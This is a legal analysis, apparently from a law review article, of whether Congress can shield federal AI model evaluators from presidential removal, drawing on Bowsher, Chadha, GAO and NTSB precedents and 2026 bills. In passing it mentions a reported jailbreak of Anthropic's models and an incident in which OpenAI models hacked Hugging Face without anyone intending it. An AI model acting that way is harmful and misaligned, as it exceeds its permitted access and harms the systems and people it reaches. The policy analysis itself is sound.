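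Baker and colleagues report that the administration has moved the Merit Systems Protection Board's own lawyers, who draft decisions for the members to issue, into Schedule Policy/Career. This is a worrying precedent for AI testers, even if their work might seem too technical for a category based on policy. Testers who draft a finding for the director do comparable work, and choosing which dangers to test for and how much uncertainty to accept looks more like policy than checking a legal citation does.

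A Secretary who could not fire the director could still have the evaluator's senior testers reclassified and then dismiss those who produced unwelcome results. Congress could prevent this by prohibiting anyone from moving the evaluator's technical posts into the new category. That prohibition would have a stronger constitutional basis than the director's protection, because it would cover only employees. The Secretary could still leave posts vacant or cut the budget for computing, which a large test may need as much as staff.

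### A director under the Commerce Secretary

Congress could create one evaluation director in the Commerce Department instead of the example evaluator's five members. The Commerce Secretary would appoint her for seven years and could remove her only on the FTC's three grounds. She would hold power (a), testing models, and power (b), certifying that a model had crossed the danger threshold. The Secretary would hold power (c), deciding on halts, and the government's lawyers would hold power (d), suing to enforce them.

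This works only if the director is an inferior officer. *Edmond v. United States* (1997) concerned judges whom the Transportation Secretary had appointed to a Coast Guard appeals court. Scalia wrote that an inferior officer is someone whose work a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee directs and supervises "at some level." The judges qualified because another official could take them off the court without cause and a higher tribunal in the executive branch could reverse their decisions.

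*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) is the closest model for a protected evaluator. The Commerce Secretary appointed patent judges who could cancel patents, and nobody else in the executive branch could review their decisions. The Court held that inferior officers could not have that much power. An appeals court had tried to fix this by making the judges removable at will. The justices instead kept the judges' removal protection and let the Senate-confirmed director of the Patent Office review their decisions. They did not rule that the protection was constitutional, so a lawyer defending the evaluation director could cite the arrangement as an example, but not as a ruling that such protection is constitutional.

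The health secretary in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* could both dismiss the medical panel's members and overrule them. The evaluation director's status would depend much more on review because the Secretary could not dismiss her at will. Congress would need to let the Secretary reject any certificate before it bound a developer, even if the Secretary accepted the test results but thought the benefits justified the danger. The Court in *Braidwood* also held that the secretary could fire the panel's members at will even though the statute called them "independent," so using that word in the director's statute may not be enough to protect her from dismissal.

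If nobody could overrule her findings, the director would be a principal officer. The Commerce Secretary could not lawfully appoint her, and after *Slaughter*, Congress could not protect her from removal if her findings bound private companies. So Congress can protect the person who makes the finding only by giving the final decision to someone else. Here that would be the Secretary, whom the President can fire for ordering a halt or for refusing to block one.

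The Secretary's position solves the problem from *Free Enterprise Fund*, where two layers of protection separated the President from the audit board, because here there is only one. The wording in *Seila Law* is harder to satisfy. Congress could improve the director's chances by writing the danger threshold into the statute, so that she made little policy, and by having someone else manage the budget and hiring. But the person who controlled the budget could then withhold money from an investigation.

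### A finding that the Secretary must reject

The protected director could still make a dangerous release harder to hide. The statute would require her to send a written finding to the Secretary and to Congress by a fixed date. The Secretary would then have, say, ten days to reject it in a signed statement with reasons; otherwise, the halt would take effect. This default should be compatible with her being an inferior officer, because after *Arthrex* a patent judge's decision can stand unless the head of the Patent Office chooses to review it.

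Commission members who fear dismissal may never write down an unwelcome finding. With a protected director, a President who wants the model released needs a Cabinet secretary to sign the decision. If the model later helps someone build a weapon, the public will know who received the warning and what reason that person gave for ignoring it. The Association of Administrative Law Judges (2026), in its brief for the dismissed immigration judges, argues similarly that in agency hearings, an independent first decision followed by a senior official's review promotes both fairness and accountability. The association's members have an obvious interest in keeping their own protection, but the argument supports dividing the work between the director and the Secretary.

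Embarrassment may not stop a determined President. He could announce that the finding was wrong, and few voters could judge a dispute about test methods. Much of the evidence might be classified or contain the developer's trade secrets. In that case the director should at least be able to publish her conclusion and give the details to congressional committees.

The Secretary could also interfere before the director reached a finding, by telling the director to use an easier test or to stop testing after a week. Congress could forbid such instructions but still let the Secretary reject the finding. A court that read *Edmond* strictly might object, because Scalia wrote of officers whose work others direct as well as supervise. The best compromise is probably to let the Secretary publish general testing standards before anyone knows which model they will affect, and to bar private instructions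 about a particular test.

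## Bowsher v. Synar: evaluators that answer to Congress or only investigate

An evaluation director in the Commerce Department always has a boss whom the President can fire. Congress could avoid that by moving the evaluators into the legislative branch, where it already has auditors and budget analysts. *Slaughter* left room for agencies that assist Congress, and the majority also cited a 1989 dissent in which Justice Scalia accepted that an agency could belong to no branch if it had "no governmental power."

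But an evaluator is of little use if nobody acts on its findings. Two decisions from the 1980s limit how Congress can turn an expert's finding, or its own vote, into an order.

### The report that bound the President

The more important decision is the Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling to zero by 1991. The law required automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit was too far above the limit.

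The President's budget office and Congress's budget office each estimated the deficit, calculated how much to cut from each program, and sent the figures to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). He reviewed the estimates, reached his own conclusions and reported them to the President, who had to order the cuts exactly as the report specified.

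Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, and a union of federal employees sued. The justices struck down the automatic cuts seven to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion relied on a 1921 law that let Congress remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for inefficiency, neglect of duty and a few other causes, though Congress had never done so. Burger reasoned that an official has to obey whoever can remove him, so Congress controlled the Comptroller General. The Comptroller General was also executing the law, because he had to interpret the statute, judge uncertain economic facts and tell the President what to do. Congress may control the execution of a law only by passing another one.

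The law's defenders said the job was close to arithmetic. Burger disagreed, and a deficit forecast does depend on guesses about growth, interest rates and unemployment. Deciding whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon takes at least as much judgment.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, reached the same result without relying on the removal power. He thought the Comptroller General was an agent of Congress because most of his duties served Congress, and he thought Congress can't let its agent make policy for the whole country. On this view, Congress could not have saved the law by giving up its power to remove the Comptroller General.

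Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, saw no sense in striking down a major law to preserve a removal power that nobody had used in 65 years. He would instead have struck down the removal power if Congress ever tried to use it. Burger replied that Congress had already written a substitute procedure into the deficit law in case a court rejected the first one.

Justice Byron White, also dissenting, pointed out that a joint resolution goes to the President for signature, so Congress could not easily remove the Comptroller General without the President. He also emphasized that the Supreme Court had not limited such powers to officials whom the President can remove at will. In 1986, then, Congress could still have given the job to an independent commission. *Bowsher* barred Congress from giving the power to make binding findings to an official it controls, and *Slaughter* now mostly bars it from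 giving that power to officials independent of both Congress and the President.

An AI evaluator in the legislative branch would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason if its finding automatically stopped a developer. Congress would set the danger threshold, the evaluator would decide whether a model had crossed it, and the halt would follow, much as spending cuts followed the Comptroller General's report in *Bowsher*. The evaluator's position would be worse than the Comptroller General's because its finding would bind a private company rather than the President, and Roberts defined executive power partly by its use against private parties.

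A defender could argue that the statute itself stops the developer and the evaluator only reports a fact. Congress has long passed laws that take effect when someone finds that a condition exists. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a law that imposed tariffs when the President found that a foreign country treated American goods unfairly. The deficit law in *Bowsher* worked similarly, but the Comptroller General made the finding, and the Court rejected that arrangement.

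### Why Congress can't halt a model by resolution

If the evaluator only reported to Congress and the House then voted to stop the model, that vote would be invalid under *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had come to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the statute let either house of Congress reverse such a decision, and in December 1975 the House did so without debate or a recorded vote.

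The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional. A congressional action that changes the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress is legislation, so both houses must pass it and the President must have a chance to veto it. A House resolution ordering a developer to halt would be unconstitutional because it would change the developer's duties without meeting these requirements. A resolution passed by both houses would also be unconstitutional if Congress did not send it to the President.

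Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result because the House had acted like a court. It had decided that six particular people did not qualify to stay, without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. His objection applies equally to a vote on one company's model.

### A finding that forces a vote

The deficit law's fallback procedure is a better guide for Congress. If a court struck down the Comptroller General's role, the two budget offices would send their report to a joint committee, which would have five days to put the figures into a joint resolution. Both houses would then have to vote on the resolution without amendments. The cuts would take effect only if it passed and the President signed it. Congress enacted that year's cuts as an ordinary law within weeks of the *Bowsher* decision.

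An AI statute could work the same way. If an evaluator in the legislative branch reported that a model had crossed the threshold, a prewritten bill to halt the model would come to the floor of both houses within, say, ten days, with limited debate and no filibuster in the Senate. The evaluator's finding would decide when Congress votes but not what happens to the developer, so *Bowsher* should not bar the arrangement. The halt would satisfy *Chadha* because it would be an ordinary law.

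But the President can veto an ordinary law. In 2019 Congress used a fast-vote provision to pass a resolution ending the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed it, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds vote needed to override. A President who would have fired an evaluator over a halt would presumably also veto the bill.

A majority can also avoid the vote. Each house can change its own procedures, even those it has written into a statute. In March 2025 House Republicans wanted to prevent a vote on the emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs. The statute gave a committee a set number of calendar days before members could force a vote, so the House passed a rule that no day for the rest of the year's session would count as a calendar day. Congressional leaders could use the same method to protect a company.

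The developer might argue that a law against a single model is a bill of attainder, a punishment that a legislature imposes without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. TikTok made this argument against the 2024 law that required its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument because the law protected national security and was not a punishment, and a halt based on a documented test would have a similar defense. But Trump told the Justice Department throughout 2025 not to enforce the TikTok law, and a President who disagreed with a halt passed by Congress might also leave it unenforced.

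In 1987 Congress tried again to fix the deficit law, this time by having the President's budget office determine the final figures. This was constitutional, but the President could fire the person making the forecast. Critics soon accused the office of assuming strong growth so that the deficit would appear to meet the limit.

### Testing and subpoenas

Congress has much more freedom when it only wants information. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which Roberts cited for this point, concerned the Federal Election Commission. Leaders of the House and Senate had chosen four of its six voting members. The Supreme Court held that members chosen this way could not make rules or sue to enforce the election laws. They could still investigate and publish information, because Congress could have assigned that work to one of its own committees.

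Congressional leaders could therefore appoint an AI evaluator's director without involving the President. They already choose the director of the Congressional Budget Office, and either house can remove that director by resolution. The evaluator could test models, hold hearings and publish reports, including ones that name a company and describe a danger in detail.

If developers refuse to cooperate, a committee can subpoena documents and testimony for a legitimate legislative purpose. Preparing a law on dangerous AI models clearly qualifies, but a committee can't use a subpoena to punish a company or establish that it has committed a crime. It is less clear whether a subpoena could compel a developer to let outside testers experiment on an unreleased model for several weeks, since that is more than handing over records. Congress would do better to explicitly require such access.

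Enforcement is another weakness. Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The Senate can ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas against private parties, so an evaluator that worked with a Senate committee would depend less on the Justice Department.

Congress created a somewhat similar body in 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment, to advise it on science. Its board had equal numbers of members from each party. The President could not fire its director, but a new Republican majority in Congress closed the office in 1995 by ending its funding.

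### How the Government Accountability Office is protected

GAO has lasted much longer, and the way Congress protects its head is worth copying. A commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three candidates for Comptroller General. The President nominates one, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a single 15-year term. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by impeachment, or by joint resolution for listed causes after notice and a hearing, but it has never removed one. The statute gives the President no removal power.

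*Bowsher* immediately took a power away from the Comptroller General, but it now protects the office from the President. The Court held that the Comptroller General works for Congress, so it would be hard for a President to argue that the Comptroller General is a subordinate who uses the President's power.

Some of the office's duties still look executive. After the ruling, GAO listed several that Congress had added since 1921, including a seat on a board that guaranteed loans to Chrysler and the power to sue for the release of money that a President refuses to spend. After *Buckley* and *Slaughter*, the power to sue is the most doubtful. The Comptroller General has used it only once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the government released the money.

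The office's legal protection mattered in 2025, when GAO found that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld funds from several programs. The administration disputed the findings, and its budget director, Russell Vought, said that an office like GAO should not exist. The Department of Government Efficiency tried to place a team at GAO, which refused because it belongs to the legislative branch. Trump did not fire Comptroller General Gene Dodaro. House Republicans posed a more serious threat by proposing to cut the office's budget by about half, but the law Congress passed in November kept its funding roughly level.

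Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended in December 2025, which opened a dispute over who would choose his successor. The President makes the nomination, and the statute does not plainly say that he must choose from the commission's list. But Congress had excluded GAO from the law that lets a President fill vacant posts temporarily, and the Comptroller General may designate an acting head. Orice Williams Brown, a longtime GAO official, took that role. An AI evaluator's statute should have a similar rule, because a President who has to wait for a vacancy can still gain control if he may fill the post without Senate confirmation.

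### The Library of Congress

Despite its name, the Library of Congress had no such rule. The President appoints the Librarian for ten years with the Senate's consent, and the statute has no removal clause. On May 8, 2025, Trump fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden, by email, then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Library staff did not accept Blanche's authority and continued to work under Hayden's deputy.

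Two days after Hayden's dismissal, the White House fired Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library. The day before, her office had published a draft report concluding that some uses of copyrighted works to train AI models would probably be unlawful. The timing does not prove that the report caused her dismissal. She sued, arguing that only a lawfully appointed Librarian could remove her and that Trump had no authority to give Blanche that job.

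A district judge refused to reinstate Perlmutter, but in September 2025 a divided D.C. Circuit panel let her keep working during the appeal. The majority thought it mattered that she advised Congress. The dissenting judge thought she exercised executive power because her office registers copyrights and issues regulations. In October 2026 the government again asked the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her. It argued that the Supreme Court's decision for Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve does not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office during her suit, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

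The Library both advises Congress and regulates private parties, so each side in the case can cite the function that supports its position. An AI evaluator in the legislative branch would have the same problem if Congress later gave it a small regulatory job, such as registering models or deciding which developers must submit to testing.

### Alvin Brown and the National Transportation Safety Board

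Congress could also leave the evaluator in the executive branch and limit it to investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the best-known agency of this kind, investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, determines their probable causes and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, can reject the Board's recommendations but must reply and explain why. The Board's five members serve five-year terms and can be removed on the same three grounds as FTC commissioners.

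Congress separated the Board from the Transportation Department in 1974 because the Board often has to judge the government's conduct. In January 2025, for example, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people, while the FAA's air traffic controllers were handling both aircraft. An AI evaluator would have a similar conflict if it had to investigate a model the armed forces were using.

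On May 5, 2025, a White House official emailed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member of the Board, that his position was terminated, without giving grounds. In a brief filed that August, Democracy Forward (2025), the legal group representing Brown, argued that Congress could protect members of expert commissions that lack substantial executive power from removal, and that the Board was such a commission. This was a good argument while *Humphrey's Executor* was still law.

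Brown later added a claim of racial discrimination. He and Robert Primus, whom Trump had fired from a board that regulates railroads, said that the administration was dismissing Black leaders across the government (Funk 2025). Meanwhile, Trump nominated John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, to replace Brown. The Senate confirmed DeLeeuw 50 to 45 in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026). Brown then filed a second suit, asking the court to remove DeLeeuw and reinstate him (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Brown v. Deleeuw*).

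The Board lost another member in March 2026, when Trump dismissed Todd Inman. According to Fortune (2026), Inman was the lead member at the scene of the Washington collision and oversaw the early investigation of a cargo plane crash in Kentucky that killed 15 people.

Judge Dabney Friedrich of the federal district court in Washington dismissed both of Brown's suits on October 31, 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, she held that under *Slaughter* the Board's members exercise executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from removal by the President. She rejected the discrimination claim because the dismissal was neutral on its face, but left Brown free to refile it. The docket showed no appeal by mid-November, and his term expires at the end of December, so he could regain little of it.

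The ruling weakens the argument that a body with no power to regulate can stay independent within the executive branch. But the Board does more than investigate and recommend. It hears appeals from pilots and mechanics whose licenses the FAA has suspended or revoked, and its decisions bind the FAA unless a court overturns them. Deciding cases in-house was one of the three FTC powers that Roberts called executive. The Board can also subpoena evidence and go to court if a company refuses to provide it. A body that only studied AI models with their developers' consent could argue that its case is different. The ruling also comes from a district court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

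In November 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel considered whether Trump could remove members of two small government boards, and it may soon say more about agencies at the edge of executive power (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). Until an appeals court rules, an investigative evaluator is safer in the legislative branch than in the executive branch.

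### How much a finding can do

The case for protecting evaluators from removal weakens as their findings become more binding. This constitutional rule roughly matches the policy argument for protecting testers while keeping whoever orders a halt accountable to voters.

If Congress wants to protect the example evaluator's testers, it should therefore limit them to power (a) and to certificates with no automatic legal effect, and give them protections like GAO's.

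A law that automatically barred federal agencies from buying any model the evaluator certified as dangerous would probably fail too, even though it seems milder than a halt. An official of Congress would be telling the executive branch how to spend money, as the Comptroller General did in *Bowsher*.

Lawsuits offer a safer way to give a finding some force. Congress keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of suits for damages, partly so that the Board can concentrate on preventing the next accident. For AI, it could instead let injured people show a jury that the evaluator had warned the developer before the harm. The finding would not bind anyone, because the jury could reject it, but a developer that ignored a public warning would risk paying heavy damages. This threat works only if the harm is small enough that someone can sue afterward and the developer can pay.

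## The federal AI evaluator and the 2026 bills

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, tests advanced AI models for the federal government but can't order a developer to stop. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary used export law to impose restrictions that made a company withdraw two models. Three proposals in Congress would give the department explicit power to block dangerous models.

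### A testing center without its own statute

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, after an executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurements. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced he would turn the institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact with the government.

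CAISI has no founding statute and relies on NIST's general authority, so a Secretary can rename it, change its mission or close it without a vote in Congress. It is "non-regulatory," as Whitford noted in *US AI standards director Chris Fall departs after brief tenure* (2026). It tests models by agreement with their developers, and its findings have no automatic legal effect. Of the example evaluator's powers, it has part of (a) and none of the others.

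Congress has considered giving the center a basis in statute. A text from the House Science Committee (June 2026) would require the Secretary to establish a similar center within NIST. According to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*, a separate draft that month from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give the center $300 million to evaluate frontier models for three years. A statute establishing the center would stop a Secretary from closing it, but would not by itself stop anyone from replacing the director.

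The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office and revoked the order that led to its creation. In April 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. While he was still being hired, the department chose Chris Fall instead, Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director (ANSI's *Movers and Shakers*, 2026).

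No statute gives the head of CAISI special protection from removal. A director from the career civil service would have the ordinary protections that helped Mary Comans, but a political appointee would not. The President appointed Raman to his NIST post with the Senate's consent and can dismiss him at will. These changes show how easily the department can replace the person in charge of testing, though none of them shows that a director lost the job over a test result.

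### The June order and the Anthropic models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. It also gave the Treasury, War and Commerce Secretaries 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They were to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model." *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, reports that the order disclaimed any power to require a license.

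Ten days later, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He required a special license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes the company as saying that it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers.

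Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safety restrictions. The company replied that other models on the market carried the same risk, and that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

The department partly relented on June 26. Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On June 30 he lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the original ban also shut out cyber defenders working for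 US allies.

Lutnick could act this quickly because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country much like sending it abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called his application of the law unprecedented because it covered the mere use of a model. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein nevertheless thought the order "facially plausible" and said export controls could create a licensing system in practice (Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*).

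Export law gives the government only a limited power to halt an AI model. A developer able to check every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans, and the letter did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using the models or training new ones. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim or argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers, but it could not have made the usual argument that his decision was arbitrary.

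The President can fire Lutnick at will, yet Lutnick's letter took a leading U.S. AI company's best models off the market. A commission that had to hold a hearing would probably have taken longer. The episode is evidence against a simple version of the case for removal protection, which holds that officials who fear the President never stop a major company.

But the public could not tell whether safety was the real reason. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let them be used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In March Judge Rita Lin, who was hearing the company's challenge, rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government makes a company a saboteur. A different court upheld a related designation in September.

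Lutnick may have had strong evidence about the jailbreak, but the government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analyzed it. The new process for measuring dangerous abilities was almost certainly unfinished, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). A published finding from a tester protected from at-will removal would have helped outsiders distinguish a safety measure from retaliation, and it would also have helped Lutnick if the danger was real.

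The June order's voluntary framework soon looked less voluntary, when OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system whose rules the administration had still not released in October. In late September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence," and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them.

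### Who would decide under the three proposals

The three main proposals in Congress at the start of December 2026, none of which is law, would all put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. All three would also let the government block a dangerous model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill on July 23. That version would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, described this as a power to intervene only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Private organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would review developers' safety plans. Their reports would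 go to an Under Secretary and be exempt from public-records requests, according to PolicyRisk. Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, keeps a power to block models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on outside organizations for much of the checking. Schiff had argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

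The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, a power Jacobs described as "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of AI research.

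| Proposal | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a model | The President's control | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organizations | Commerce Department; the Secretary in the July version | Can dismiss the Secretary at will | Ordinary review unless Congress limits it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Commerce Department regulator, by refusing approval | Can dismiss the Secretary above the regulator at will | Ordinary review unless Congress limits it |
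| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Can dismiss the Secretary at will | Ordinary review unless Congress limits it; sponsors promise due process |

The President appoints the Commerce Secretary with the Senate's consent, and no statute limits the President's grounds for dismissing the Secretary. A for-cause clause for the new regulator would not change much, because *Slaughter* almost certainly rules out that protection for the head of an agency that can refuse a company permission to release its product. The SAFE AI draft's evaluators would have a better claim to protection as subordinates if someone else made the binding decision.

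Ordinary court review would still improve on export law. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a developer can ask a judge to set aside a final order that is arbitrary, lacks factual support or exceeds the agency's authority. Judges usually defer to an agency on technical predictions, so a well-documented halt would have a good chance of surviving, but one based on a secret allegation would be harder for the Secretary to defend.

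The SAFE AI draft would give the Secretary the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months later. During those months, the Secretary could stop models before the system for producing reliable evidence about them was fully in place. That resembles what happened to Anthropic, except that the developer would have a clearer law to cite in court.

### Earlier ideas about independence

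In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing system for advanced AI under an "independent oversight body." Their one-page framework had no provision for how a President could remove the body's leaders. Two years later they introduced a bill that would instead put an evaluation program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part in the program before using an advanced system in commerce (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

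The Energy Secretary, another Cabinet secretary whom the President can fire at will, would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. According to the U.S. Senate text, the program would develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including nationalization, so decisions on that scale would start with the Secretary.

A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down risky AI systems. Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Homeland Security may be better than the Commerce Department at responding to an attack in progress, but its head is no more independent than the Commerce Secretary.

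### Confirmation and qualifications

Since Congress can't protect the person who orders a halt from removal, it has to rely on other safeguards. Senate confirmation lets senators reject a nominee who is unqualified or too close to a developer, but it doesn't protect the official from removal once confirmed.

A President who fires a confirmed official may also be able to install an acting one. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act generally allows acting service for 210 days, and longer while the Senate considers a nominee. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies when the vacancy results from a firing. If it does, an acting official would have plenty of time to approve a model. Congress could exclude the post from the Act, as it did for the Government Accountability Office, and name a particular career official to fill in. The President could still fire that official or try to transfer her, so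 this safeguard would depend partly on her protections against both.

Congress can also require expertise. After Hurricane Katrina, it required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. When President George W. Bush signed the law, he objected that this requirement excluded many good candidates. In May 2025 the Trump administration dismissed Cameron Hamilton, the agency's acting head, a day after he told Congress that he did not think the agency should be abolished. His replacement, David Richardson, had no background in emergency management. Both men were temporary leaders, so the administration never had to show the Senate that either met the requirements for the permanent post.

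Congress would need to apply an AI regulator's qualification requirements to acting heads too. These requirements can keep out someone who doesn't understand a test result, but a President could probably still find a capable engineer who thinks the danger is exaggerated and will interpret the result as the President wants.

### Quorums and supermajorities after a firing

Congress has more leverage over a commission than over a single Secretary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate could deny a commission a quorum by refusing to confirm new members. But the labor board's loss of its quorum suggested that a quorum requirement protects the public only if a model stays blocked while the commission can't act.

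Suppose the example evaluator's members have no removal protection, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The President fires the two who oppose a model's release and keeps the three who support it.

| Voting rule | If developers need approval before release | If developers may release unless the commission objects |
|---|---|---|
| No quorum; simple majority | The three members approve the model | The three members let the release go ahead |
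| Quorum of three; simple majority | The three members approve the model | The three members let the release go ahead |
| Quorum of four | The model stays blocked until a fourth member arrives | Nobody can issue a halt |
| Four votes needed to act | The model stays blocked until a fourth member agrees | Nobody can issue a halt |

The Federal Election Commission shows how a supermajority rule can block enforcement. It has six seats, of which each party can hold at most three, and most important actions need four votes. In February 2025 Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, its Democratic chair. By May, after other departures, the commission had too few members to act. Candidates could still raise and spend money, but the commission couldn't vote to penalize anyone for breaking the rules.

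Orders issued without a quorum may also be invalid. When the National Labor Relations Board fell to two members at the end of 2007, those two decided almost 600 cases under authority delegated by a larger group. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the board needed at least three members to use its powers. If an AI commission ordered a halt under a similar delegation, the developer could get the order thrown out without disputing the danger.

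Congress could combine a four-vote rule for approving releases with a law that lets one or two members order a short emergency halt. If the President had already fired every member willing to order a halt, only the four-vote rule would still protect the public.

Even with a four-vote rule, a President may be able to get the fourth vote without winning over the other party. A limit of three members from one party does not require the others to come from the main opposition party, so he could nominate an independent, or someone who belongs to the other party in name only and shares his views. A friendly Senate could confirm either. By custom, Presidents have often let opposition leaders in the Senate suggest names for the minority seats, but they don't have to.

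Acting appointments could be an even faster way around the rule. The Vacancies Act excludes members of a multimember commission that runs an independent establishment, meaning an agency outside the Cabinet departments. All three current proposals would put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, where a commission would not clearly qualify for that exclusion. If Congress turned the regulator into a commission, it would therefore need to ban acting commissioners explicitly. A President can also make temporary appointments during a long Senate recess, although the Senate can prevent most of these by holding brief sessions.

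### Blocking models until someone approves them

The drug laws once had the opposite default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could generally start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, began reviewing an application to sell thalidomide. She repeatedly asked the manufacturer for more evidence and treated the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company gave up in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the law that year to require the FDA's approval before a new drug could go on sale.

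Kelsey did her job well under the old rule, but she had to keep raising objections while the company pressed her for an answer. Removing her could have let the drug through if nobody else had objected in time. Under the later rule, someone had to take responsibility for approving a drug.

Some AI proposals would repeat the older arrangement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute warns that the requirement would work only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. A President who wanted a model released could fire CAISI's director, freeze hiring and wait for the deadline to pass.

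With a default block, dismissals would delay the release instead. The President would need new members or a compliant Secretary to approve the model, and they would have to sign the decision. This is the strongest safeguard Congress can still write for a commission in the executive branch, because it does not depend on an official defying the President and staying in office. It is much weaker for a single Secretary, whom the President can replace with someone willing to sign.

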